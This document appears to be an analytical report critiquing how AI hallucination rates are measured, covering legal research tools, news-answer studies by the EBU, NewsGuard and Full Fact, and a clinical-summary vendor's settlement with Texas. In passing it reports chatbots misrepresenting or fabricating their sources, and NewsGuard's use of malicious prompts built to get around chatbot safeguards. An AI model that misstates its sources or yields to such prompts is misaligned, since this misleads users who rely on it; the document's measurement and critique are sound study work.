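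People with legal training graded every response by hand. A response was incorrect if it made any false statement, "whether material to the response or not". It was misgrounded if its statements were right but it cited a source that didn't support them or didn't apply. Incorrect and misgrounded responses both counted as hallucinations. A response was incomplete if it refused to answer, missed the point, or gave correct information without citing anything. A separate grader re-marked 48 responses without seeing the original labels and agreed with those labels 85% of the time.

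These are the results, with the last column calculated from the published counts:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same headline hallucination rate, but a lawyer would have found them very different to use. Practical Law seldom gave a complete answer, and nearly half of the complete answers it did give contained a hallucination.

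With 202 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and 27% to 39% for Westlaw, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Answer length explains some of it, since Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's averaged 219. Excluding incomplete responses, the hallucination rate was 21% for Lexis and 44% for Westlaw. If errors were independent and equally common per word, Lexis answers as long as Westlaw's would have had a rate of about 31%, which would close a little under half of that gap.

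The comparison with GPT-4 is less even because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary" but didn't tell the legal tools the same. This may have made GPT-4 guess more.

### How the mix of questions shaped the rates

Eighty questions asked about general law, including 20 from practice bar exams. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, such as whether federal disability law, as applied in one group of states, requires employers to help with an employee's difficult commute. In 22 questions the user had the law wrong, such as one asking for a case showing that a pedestrian can be guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached a solar panel. The other 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

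| Share of responses with a hallucination | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research (80) | 20% | 34% | 14% | 43% |
| Specific to a place or time (70) | 19% | 41% | 26% | 49% |
| False premise (22) | 18% | 23% | 5% | 9% |
| Factual recall (30) | 3% | 17% | 13% | 57% |
| All questions (202) | 17% | 33% | 17% | 43% |

Suppose 70% of one firm's questions are factual recall and 30% are general research. On these figures, about 8% of its responses from Lexis+ AI and 22% from Westlaw would contain hallucinations. If 70% of another firm's questions are specific to a place or time and 30% are general research, the rates would be about 19% and 39%. Lexis has the lower rate at both firms, but Westlaw's rate at the first firm isn't much higher than Lexis's at the second.

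The first firm might still be unhappy with Westlaw. Its low hallucination rate for factual recall came mostly from incomplete responses, and it answered only 2 of the 30 questions accurately.

Each tool's rate also varied with the type of question. On 20 questions about well-known rules, such as the four factors of fair use, Lexis+ AI had no hallucinations, GPT-4 had one and Westlaw had nine. On 20 questions about how one Supreme Court decision had treated another, Lexis+ AI had eight, GPT-4 had sixteen and Westlaw had five. These counts are small, but they suggest that a firm that mostly asks one type of question could see a rate far from the average.

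Artificial Lawyer's *Problematic Stanford GenAI Study Takes Aim at Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis* (2024) questioned whether deliberately misleading questions are a sound test. Excluding these false-premise questions changes the hallucination rates little. Lexis's stays at 17%, Westlaw's rises from 33% to 34%, and Practical Law's rises from 17% to 18%.

### The dispute over Westlaw

The first version of the study, from May 2024, left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The researchers said that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access, so they tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. Thomson Reuters replied that Practical Law wasn't meant for researching cases and statutes.

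Greg Lambert, who manages research services at the law firm Jackson Walker, asked Westlaw a question from the paper, "Why did Justice Ginsburg dissent in Obergefell?" Ginsburg had joined the majority. Practical Law had earlier accepted the false premise and added more false information, but Westlaw corrected it. The demonstration was effective, although the question was only an illustration in the paper and wasn't one of the 202.

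The two sides also disagreed about Thomson Reuters's refusal to give Stanford access to the Westlaw tool. Daniel Ho, one of the study's authors, said the refusals illustrated how little transparency there was in legal AI. 3 Geeks and Law Blog's *Reflections on the Stanford HAI Report on Legal AI Research Tools* (2024) objected that Thomson Reuters hadn't singled out Stanford, because it hadn't released the tool to any academic institution. Both points can be true, but the critics were right that a firm considering Westlaw could learn little from a test of Practical Law.

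Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to Westlaw, and they asked it the same questions in late May. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported a worse result for the company. Westlaw hallucinated about twice as often as Practical Law, though it also gave accurate answers about twice as often.

Meanwhile, LexisNexis was using the first version of the Stanford study in its marketing. The headline of its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024) put Lexis+ AI's rate of accurate responses at "more than three times" that of the Thomson Reuters product. That was correct, but the product was Practical Law, which had about the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI.

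In response to the Westlaw results, Dahn wrote that Thomson Reuters' internal testing showed accuracy of "approximately 90% based on how our customers use it". The company had used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each result, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford study found higher error rates partly because it included types of question that Westlaw customers rarely or never asked.

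But a different mix of the study's questions couldn't produce 90%. Westlaw's accuracy was 45% for general research, 44% for questions specific to a place or time, 73% for false premises and 7% for factual recall. Outside the false-premise questions, it didn't exceed 60% even in the study's narrower subcategories. Either customers' questions must have been much easier than the study's questions of the same type, or the company's lawyers must have graded more leniently. Dahn didn't provide the questions or define accuracy, so a buyer couldn't tell which.

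LexisNexis also said its own analysis showed a much lower rate and that the researchers had taken a "wider position" on what counts as a hallucination. It didn't publish that analysis in its reply either.

Magesh and colleagues chose challenging questions to test whether searching a database had solved the problem of hallucination, as the vendors' marketing suggested. They don't present their error rates as estimates for ordinary use, and they note that only the vendors know what lawyers really ask. Anyone who cites the study as showing that a lawyer's next Lexis answer has a one-in-six chance of being wrong is therefore claiming more than the researchers did.

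### Invented cases, misused cases and missing answers

The study's headline rates count every hallucination equally, but for a lawyer, the harm depends on the type of error and how hard it is to notice.

Citing an invented case can have serious consequences. In 2023, a New York lawyer faced sanctions for citing fictional cases from ChatGPT. But invented cases are easy to catch, because anyone who looks one up will fail to find it.

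A real case cited for something it doesn't say is harder to catch than an invented one. The link works and the case name is right, so the lawyer has to read and understand the decision to find the error. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that had overturned it. Westlaw cited a Supreme Court decision about repaying fraudulent loans for the opposite of what the Court had held. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors "potentially more dangerous" than outright fabrication. None of their ten published examples of Westlaw hallucinations involves an invented case, though one attributes a nonexistent paragraph to a real bankruptcy rule.

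An incomplete answer usually only delays a lawyer, who can see that something is missing and look elsewhere. Correct statements without citations are a little riskier because a busy lawyer may use them unchecked. Westlaw sometimes relied on overruled cases without citing them, and the researchers suspect that its software was suppressing citations to bad law. If so, this safeguard kept lawyers from seeing that an answer relied on an overruled case.

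Some of the errors counted as hallucinations were trivial. When a question asked for a citation in the standard Bluebook format, a response that left out the name of the court counted as a hallucination. Only ten questions asked for such a citation, so this rule can't have raised any tool's rate by more than five percentage points.

LexisNexis's 100% and the researchers' 17% could therefore both be correct. If every link led to a real document, the company would have kept its promise, even if one answer in six misstated the law or misused a source. It may have broken even that narrow promise, since the researchers cite a user who reported in 2024 that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025. Buyers would have learned more from separate rates for invented and misused cases. Some medical vendors report severe errors separately in a similar way. Magesh and colleagues also warned vendors that vague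 claims about hallucinations could lead to lawsuits over misleading advertising.

Misused sources were still a problem in 2026. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, a newer Thomson Reuters tool. The cases cited were real, but the court ruled that this didn't excuse the lawyer's failure to check them.

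### Old rates for new products

The Stanford figures describe products from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a second version of Lexis+ AI that April, so its 17% was already out of date when the study first appeared. It launched another assistant, Protégé, in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel followed in August. By July 2026 Thomson Reuters had its own language model, Thomson, and was publishing the model's scores on LegalBench and other tests (Thomson Reuters, 2026). But most LegalBench tasks supply the text to analyze, so a good score doesn't show that a tool can find the right case and describe it correctly.

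People still quote the 2024 figures as if they were current. LLRX warns that the study doesn't appear to apply to today's products, but it also quotes an undated post from the blog Legal AI World that relies on the study to argue that no legal AI product "currently on the market" has solved the problem. A test of 2024 products can't establish that, though it may well be true and *Farris* is some evidence for it. The journal version adds to the confusion because it came out in April 2025, about a year after the tests, with an abstract in the present tense.

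### Newer tests of legal AI

The *VLAIR* report, published in October 2025 by the American testing company Vals AI, compared three specialist legal research tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT. The 200 test questions came from law firms and were meant to represent everyday work. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. The specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. On an overall score that also covered sources and presentation, the AI products got 74% to 78%, while lawyers working without AI got 69%.

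The accuracy score is the share of possible points a tool earned, not the share of its answers that were right. Graders gave an answer three points if it was correct, two if it had minor errors, one if the errors made it unreliable, and none if it was wrong or missing. A tool would score 80% if four fifths of its answers were correct and the rest were wrong or missing, or if two fifths were correct and the rest had minor errors. A firm would much prefer the second tool, but it couldn't tell the two apart by their scores.

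The specialist tools beat ChatGPT by an average of six points on sources, which Vals AI graded separately. This gives some support to the vendors' argument that a legal database helps. But the published scores are averages, so a buyer can't tell how many answers cited a case that doesn't support the claim.

Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the report. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. A vendor has more reason to withdraw after a bad result than after a good one, so the published scores may make legal AI look better than it is.

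Harvey's benchmark tests longer pieces of work, such as reviewing a set of contracts and writing a report on a proposed takeover. In the version on Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* page, there are 120 private tasks in 24 areas of law. Three language models judge whether the work meets each criterion, and the score is the average share of judges who find that it meets all of them. A material hallucination, which reduces a task's score to zero, is one that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. These are some results from early December 2026, all at the models' maximum reasoning setting:

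| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Meta Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Astra for Law meets 94% of the criteria but passes only 21% of the tasks, because missing one criterion fails a task. An example task in LawSites' *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* has 57 criteria. Material hallucinations can account for very few of the failures, since a rate of 0.03 per task amounts to only three or four in the whole test. Most of the failed work was incomplete or wrong in some other way.

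The score can also hide large differences in hallucination. Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-6 Astra score almost the same, but Muse Spark has roughly 50 times as many material hallucinations. A partner who reviews every document closely might still prefer Muse Spark because it meets more of the criteria. GPT-6 Astra would be much safer for a firm with less time to check.

Scores from other versions of the test aren't comparable. Before the hallucination check was added, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a leading score of 14.2%, about twice what the newer Fable 5.2 gets now. Vals AI also runs Harvey's benchmark, with its own changes, and warns against comparing the two sets of results.

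The benchmark checks for hallucinations by comparing answers with the documents supplied for each task, so it measures faithfulness to a client's files more than knowledge of case law. None of the top 15 entries is a LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters product.

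## The finding that 45 percent of AI answers about news had a serious problem

The Stanford study of legal tools counted false statements and misused sources in a single rate. A study of AI answers about news, published on October 21, 2025, combined even more kinds of failure in its headline rate. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC and found that 45% of answers had at least one "significant" issue, but only 20% had a significant issue with accuracy. Problems with sources were more common, and Google's Gemini assistant accounted for more than half of them.

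### How the broadcasters ran the test

Twenty-two broadcasters from 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages for the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, they asked each assistant the same 30 questions and graded the 2,709 answers. Some broadcasters added other questions, but the answers to those don't count toward the 45 percent.

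The 30 questions came from real audience searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The organizers chose the ones that the most broadcasters had covered. Unlike SimpleQA, the study did not select questions for difficulty.

The broadcasters had 271 of their own journalists grade the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. The journalists looked at accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it editorialized, meaning that it added value judgments absent from the cited source. They rated each answer on each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it "could materially mislead the reader". Each broadcaster's project team then checked that the significant issues were well evidenced and correctly classified.

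### What makes up the 45%

The table gives the share of answers with a significant issue. The top row is from the EBU's text, and the others are calculated from its published counts.

| Significant issue | All | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 45% | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| General accuracy | 17% | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% |
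| Context | 14% | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 6% | 8% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Inaccurate quotes (answers with quotes only) | 12% | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
| Editorializing (answers using the broadcaster's content only) | 6% | 4% | 3% | 11% | 7% |

The 20% for accuracy includes both general accuracy problems and inaccurate quotes. If we also count minor issues of every kind, 81% of answers had a problem.

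Gemini gave a quarter of the answers but had 57% of the significant sourcing issues. Without Gemini, the share of answers with these issues would fall from 31% to about 18%, and the headline rate from 45% to about 34%. Yet Gemini had the lowest rate of general accuracy problems. Someone who saw only its headline rate of 76% would probably conclude that it got the facts wrong far more often than the other assistants.

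The study automatically counted an answer with no link to a specific source as having a significant sourcing issue, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link. A correct answer to "Where is Elon Musk from?" therefore counts toward the 45% if it has no link, as does the false claim that Francis was still Pope. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all made that claim over a month after his death. The EBU reasonably objects to missing links because users can't check the claims, but most people would consider naming the wrong pope a worse mistake.

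The rate also depends heavily on the question. When sourcing issues are excluded, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?"

### Free versions, special prompts and interested graders

The EBU tested the free version of every assistant at its default settings because most people probably use that setup and because, in its view, accurate news should be available to people who don't pay. The 45% figure is therefore more relevant to the general public than to a company that pays for a stronger model.

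The prompts were less typical, because the broadcasters began each one with an instruction such as "Use BBC News sources where possible" to see how the assistants handled their content. The instruction may have caused some of Gemini's problems. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources, often by crediting a broadcaster without linking to it. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The EBU suspects that Gemini was following the instruction only superficially. Few people type such an instruction, so ordinary users might see this fault less often.

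Other choices probably made the assistants look better. Many broadcasters normally try to block AI companies from their websites, but they lifted the blocks for the test. The organizers also had to settle the questions well in advance, so fewer of the stories were still developing when the assistants answered.

Journalists graded answers that drew on their own organization's work, which made sense because they know the stories and can spot subtle distortions. A BBC journalist noticed that ChatGPT placed the reopening of a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, when according to the cited article the police reopened it during his appeal. But broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, is suing OpenAI over copyright. Hiding the assistants' names prevents journalists from favoring one of them, but they could still grade all four too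 harshly.

The journalists may also have applied the scale differently from one another. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across the 23 sets of grades (the Finnish broadcaster graded in two languages). Each set had about 120 answers, so if the true rate were 45% everywhere, chance would put nearly all sets between 36% and 54%. The assistants may be worse in some languages, but EBU says differences in grading probably contributed too. EBU doesn't report how often two journalists agreed about the same answer, so a reader can't tell how much of the range comes from the graders.

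### Whether the assistants are improving

The BBC had run a smaller study on its own, with answers from December 2024. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of the 362 answers in that study to 37% of the BBC's 237 answers in the second. That drop is too large to be due to chance alone, but the drop in significant accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance.

The two rounds weren't quite the same test, however. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which probably hides some of the improvement. The second round also had fewer developing stories, which would exaggerate the improvement.

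The EBU said in an October press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025). The 45% figure was already somewhat dated by then, because ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 since the test.

### How the figure traveled

In the same press release, the broadcasters call on EU and national regulators to enforce existing laws on digital services, media pluralism and the integrity of information. These are different concerns, and the 45% isn't a good measure of any of them. A regulator worried about false information would do better to start from the 20% figure for accuracy. The study also has a more specific figure for regulators worried about how assistants treat publishers' work. Of the answers that used a participating broadcaster's content as a source, 15% misrepresented it with significant inaccuracies.

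On its web page for the study, the EBU says that AI "routinely misrepresents news content", and a reader could easily take the 45% as the rate of misrepresentation. The News International's headline, *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, makes that link explicitly, though the article correctly refers to answers with "at least one significant issue". Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reported that 51% of answers in the BBC's earlier study "contained errors", but that figure covered significant issues of every kind, including poor sourcing and missing context.

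A later study of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok found an even wider gap between the combined failure rate and the rate of factual errors. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% had a factual error. Adding criteria to a combined rate can raise it but not lower it, so two such rates are comparable only if they use the same criteria.

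### NewsGuard and the chatbots that stopped declining

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. In September 2025, it announced that leading chatbots "Spread Falsehoods in the News 35% of the Time", up from 18% a year earlier (NewsGuard, 2025).

NewsGuard based its prompts on ten false claims rather than ordinary questions about the news. It wrote three prompts about each claim: a neutral one, a leading one that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious one designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). So two thirds of the prompts pushed the chatbot toward the falsehood.

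Part of the increase came from chatbots declining to answer less often. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that they declined 31% of prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025, and links the change to their adoption of web search.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
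| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim, as a share of prompts answered | 26% | 35% |

Among the questions the chatbots answered, the rate at which they repeated the false claim rose by about a third instead of doubling. They also debunked more claims. NewsGuard's broader "fail rate", which counts declining to answer as a failure, fell from 49% to 35%, though the subtitle of the same press release says that the "average fail rate doubles".

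The year-on-year comparison is also shaky because NewsGuard tests different claims each time. In its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time. The rate then rose 15 points in a month, nearly as much as it rose over the whole year to August. By January 2026 it was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Four months later, The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) still cited the 35% figure.

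The results for individual chatbots are even less certain because each answered only 30 prompts. The Decoder reports that Gemini repeated false claims in 16.67% of its answers, or 5 out of 30, which has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 35%. That was the second-best result in NewsGuard's test, and Perplexity repeated false claims almost half the time. In the EBU study, Perplexity had the best overall rate and Gemini the worst. Someone choosing among the four assistants in both studies would have picked Gemini on NewsGuard's results and Perplexity on EBU's.

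NewsGuard's figure also reached policymakers in a muddled form. The summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, repeats the rise from 18% to 35% but omits that every prompt concerned a false claim. It also says chatbots give false or misleading information "up to 40% of the time", although Perplexity's rate was higher. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to report it as the organization's official view.

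More recently, NewsGuard has gone back to counting abstentions as failures in a headline. Lin and Blachez (2026) report in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The gap exists mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. Those refusals matter to someone who wants to learn about a topic Beijing considers sensitive, but the 53% figure doesn't mean that the chatbots repeated propaganda in half of their answers.

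### Full Fact and answers that change

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a trial in February 2026 to see how chatbots handled claims it was about to debunk. Its reporters put a neutral question about each claim to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models, then asked again after publishing their article. Full Fact (2026) found 39 major errors in five months, many of them about fake or mislabeled images. It doesn't say how many answers it checked, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

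Some of the answers improved after Full Fact published its articles, which the chatbots often cited. But Grok introduced a new error. It had correctly answered that Britain hadn't banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. It later corrected a false quotation in its first answer, but then gave the false information that Mamdani wasn't the mayor.

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had tested their developer services instead of their consumer products, and Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. Google said when it retested the claims on the Gemini website, Gemini "consistently debunked" them. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when articles debunking many of the claims were already online. The retest is therefore weak evidence of what Gemini's users would have seen when the claims were new.

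In October 2026 Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a more systematic benchmark. Full Fact's staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They graded repeated answers to 22 of the questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political topics.

Full Fact calls the results "mixed". Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. In a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer altogether. The EBU study couldn't have detected this kind of change, because each broadcaster collected only one answer to each question from each assistant. Asking daily shows how stable a chatbot is on those 22 questions,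 but estimating how often it gets other questions wrong would require asking more questions.

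## Pieces Technologies: a claimed one error in 100,000 clinical summaries

Unlike the EBU's 45%, which combined many kinds of failure, the rate advertised by Pieces Technologies counted only the worst errors. The Dallas company, whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment, claimed fewer than one "severe" hallucination per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general called the company's figures "likely inaccurate" and settled with Pieces, which stood by its figures. Supporting a rate that low would require reviewing about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error.

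### What Pieces advertised

Pieces Technologies (2023) announced in August 2023 that its software had written more than 1 million summaries for over 72,000 hospital patients in seven months. The top of the press release gave a hallucination rate of "<.001", and the text gave a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%. The two figures agree if .001 is a fraction rather than a percentage. Chief executive Ruben Amarasingham said the company was "on track" for less than one severe error in 1 million summaries.

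The rates in the settlement are much lower than 0.1%. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the settlement cites two company claims, a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and fewer than one "severe" hallucination per 100,000. These are the same number, although the different names and formats make them look like two results. A million summaries could contain up to 1,000 severe errors at a rate of 0.1%, and up to 10 at 0.001%.

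Pieces may have cut its rate a hundredfold after August 2023, since Amarasingham said it was improving rapidly. But ".001" and ".001%" are easy to confuse, and a percent sign added by mistake would also make the rate look a hundred times lower. The advertised rates were probably per summary, because Amarasingham's target was. If they were per sentence, about one in 3,300 summaries of 30 sentences would contain a severe error.

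A hospital would have needed to know how Pieces counted errors, but the 2023 release says little about that. It credits the low rate to a mix of AI techniques and human supervision, but it doesn't define "severe" or say how many summaries anyone checked. Pieces said it guaranteed the rate in its contracts, but a hospital can enforce that guarantee only if it can tell when the rate is too high.

The release also quotes a hospital executive who praised the low percentage of edits that clinicians made. Few edits could mean that the summaries were accurate, or that busy staff weren't checking them closely. Pieces compared its error rate with studies in which as many as 10% of patients' medical records had serious factual errors. The two rates aren't comparable, because a whole medical record is usually much longer than one summary and has more room for an error.

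### The settlement and the company's reply

In a press release announcing the agreement, the Texas Attorney General's office (2024) said that at least four major Texas hospitals had been giving Pieces their patients' data in real time, and that the company's metrics may have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. The release includes neither a corrected error rate nor an explanation of how investigators concluded that the advertised rate was probably wrong.

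Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. In a statement published in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company said the press release misrepresented the agreement, which dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates and didn't mention product safety. It also said there was no evidence of risk to the public. Pieces had spent several years building its own system for classifying hallucinations by severity, and it pointed out that the industry had no common system.

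Pieces was right about that, and the lack of a common system made its own definition more important. Some of the coverage dropped the word "severe". The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, for example, describes the claim as an error rate of less than 1 per 100,000. A hospital that read the claim that way would expect almost no errors of any kind.

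Under the agreement, Pieces has to disclose the following in its marketing whenever it advertises a metric or benchmark:

- what the metric means
- how the company calculated it

It also has to give its customers documentation that covers:

- the types of data and models used to train its products
- what the products are for
- known or reasonably knowable limitations and risks to patients and healthcare providers
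- misuses that could make inaccurate output or harm more likely

The agreement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance" and lasts five years, though Pieces says the state can end it after one year on request. Under Section 17.58 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, a breach is prima facie evidence that the company violated the state's consumer protection law, meaning it is enough to prove a violation unless the company can rebut it. The assurance doesn't stop individuals from suing.

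The case doesn't seem to have hurt the company much. Pieces had announced $25 million in new funding about a week earlier, with two health systems among the investors. Smarter Technologies bought it in September 2025, by which time Pieces' software had produced more than 10 million documents. The buyer gave no hallucination rate in its announcement, but it promised a new product "ensuring every note is accurate". Taken literally, that is a stronger claim than the one Texas objected to, but it includes no number for a regulator to question.

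### How many summaries someone would have to check

Suppose reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors. The true rate, *p*, could still be above zero, because the sample may have missed the bad ones. If errors are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

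*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If reviewers find no severe errors in 1,000 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The table applies the rule to the three rates Pieces mentioned, and also shows the number of summaries needed if reviewers find one severe error instead of none.

| Severe error rate | Summaries to review if none has a severe error | Summaries to review if one does |
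|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Even a product whose error rate was as low as claimed could easily fail this test. If its true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, a sample of 300,000 would contain three severe errors on average and have only a 5% chance of containing none. A product with one-tenth that error rate would still have at least one severe error in such a sample about a quarter of the time.

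The cost of reading so many summaries is also a serious obstacle. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had two doctors check each AI-written note and paid each doctor £5 per note. At that price, checking 3,000 summaries would cost £30,000, which a company could easily afford, but checking 300,000 would cost £3 million.

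Hospital summaries may take much longer to check than those notes, which covered single consultations with a family doctor. Clinicians in a study reported by Clinical Trials Arena needed an average of 92 minutes to label one AI summary of detailed medical notes. At that speed, labeling 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 230 years of full-time work for one person.

The rule of three also assumes that reviewers catch every severe error. If they catch only 80%, the 300,000 becomes 375,000.

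Pieces also wrote about 14 summaries per patient, and an error in one could easily carry over into the next. In the extreme case, all of a patient's summaries would be right or wrong together, and a million summaries would amount to only 72,000 independent observations. Even if reviewers read all million and found no severe errors, the upper limit on the severe error rate for future patients would still be about 1 in 24,000.

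Pieces had generated 5.4 million summaries by September 2024, more than enough for people to review a sample of 300,000. That review would have been an enormous project, though, so the company seems more likely to have relied on software, user reports, or both. User reports would understate the error rate if staff missed most errors or didn't report them. If staff reported one severe error in ten, for instance, a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would look like 1 in 100,000.

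### Why automatic screening isn't enough

Software could check 300,000 summaries quickly and cheaply. But even if it flags none, some may contain severe errors that it can't detect, so the company has to know how many the software misses.

Suppose 1 summary in 1,000 has a severe error before screening. To reduce that to 1 in 100,000, the software has to catch 99% of these errors. By the rule of three, showing that it misses no more than 1% requires testing it on about 300 real severe errors and having it catch them all. To find 300 severe errors at a rate of 1 in 1,000, people would have to read about 300,000 summaries, as many as they would have read without the software. A different starting rate doesn't reduce the reading. If severe errors are rarer, the software can miss a larger share of them, so the test needs fewer examples, but each one takes longer to find.

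Developers can save time by planting errors in summaries and checking whether the detector finds them. This is a reasonable way to improve the detector, but planted errors may be easier to catch than the ones a model makes by itself.

If 1 summary in 100,000 has a severe error and the software wrongly flags 1 sound summary in 1,000, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real error. The company therefore can't publish the flag rate as its error rate, and people have to check the flagged summaries.

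Tortus, a British company that employed Asgari and colleagues, sells software for writing up consultations, with its own automatic checker. *Hardening The Shell*, a Tortus paper, reports that the checker raised the share of hallucination-free notes from 34% to 86% in real use, and that it removes 93% of the hallucinations detected. That may be a large improvement, but the figures leave out any hallucinations the checker missed. In its simplest mode, the software deletes whatever it identifies as a hallucination, so a false alarm can delete a correct statement. This lowers the measured hallucination rate by creating an omission.

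### What doctors found in 450 notes

Asgari and colleagues tested GPT-4 on transcripts of mock consultations, mostly from a public set. They ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, usually changing the prompt or the steps the software followed. Two doctors compared every sentence of a note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The researchers counted a statement that the transcript didn't support as a hallucination, and a clinically relevant statement missing from the note as an omission. They called either error "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

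The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, or 1.47%, and 84 of the 191 were major. They also found that the notes omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, or 3.45%, and 286 of those omissions were major. The table shows how the results differ when we count them in other ways.

| What is counted | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences, any severity | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
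| Share of sentences, major only | 0.65% of note sentences | 0.58% of transcript sentences |
| Number per 100 notes, any severity | 42 | 380 |
| Number per 100 notes, major only | 19 | 64 |

Major hallucinations look slightly more common than major omissions when counted per sentence, but there are more than three times as many major omissions per note. The per-sentence omission rate looks smaller because it is calculated over the transcripts, which had nearly four times as many sentences as the notes.

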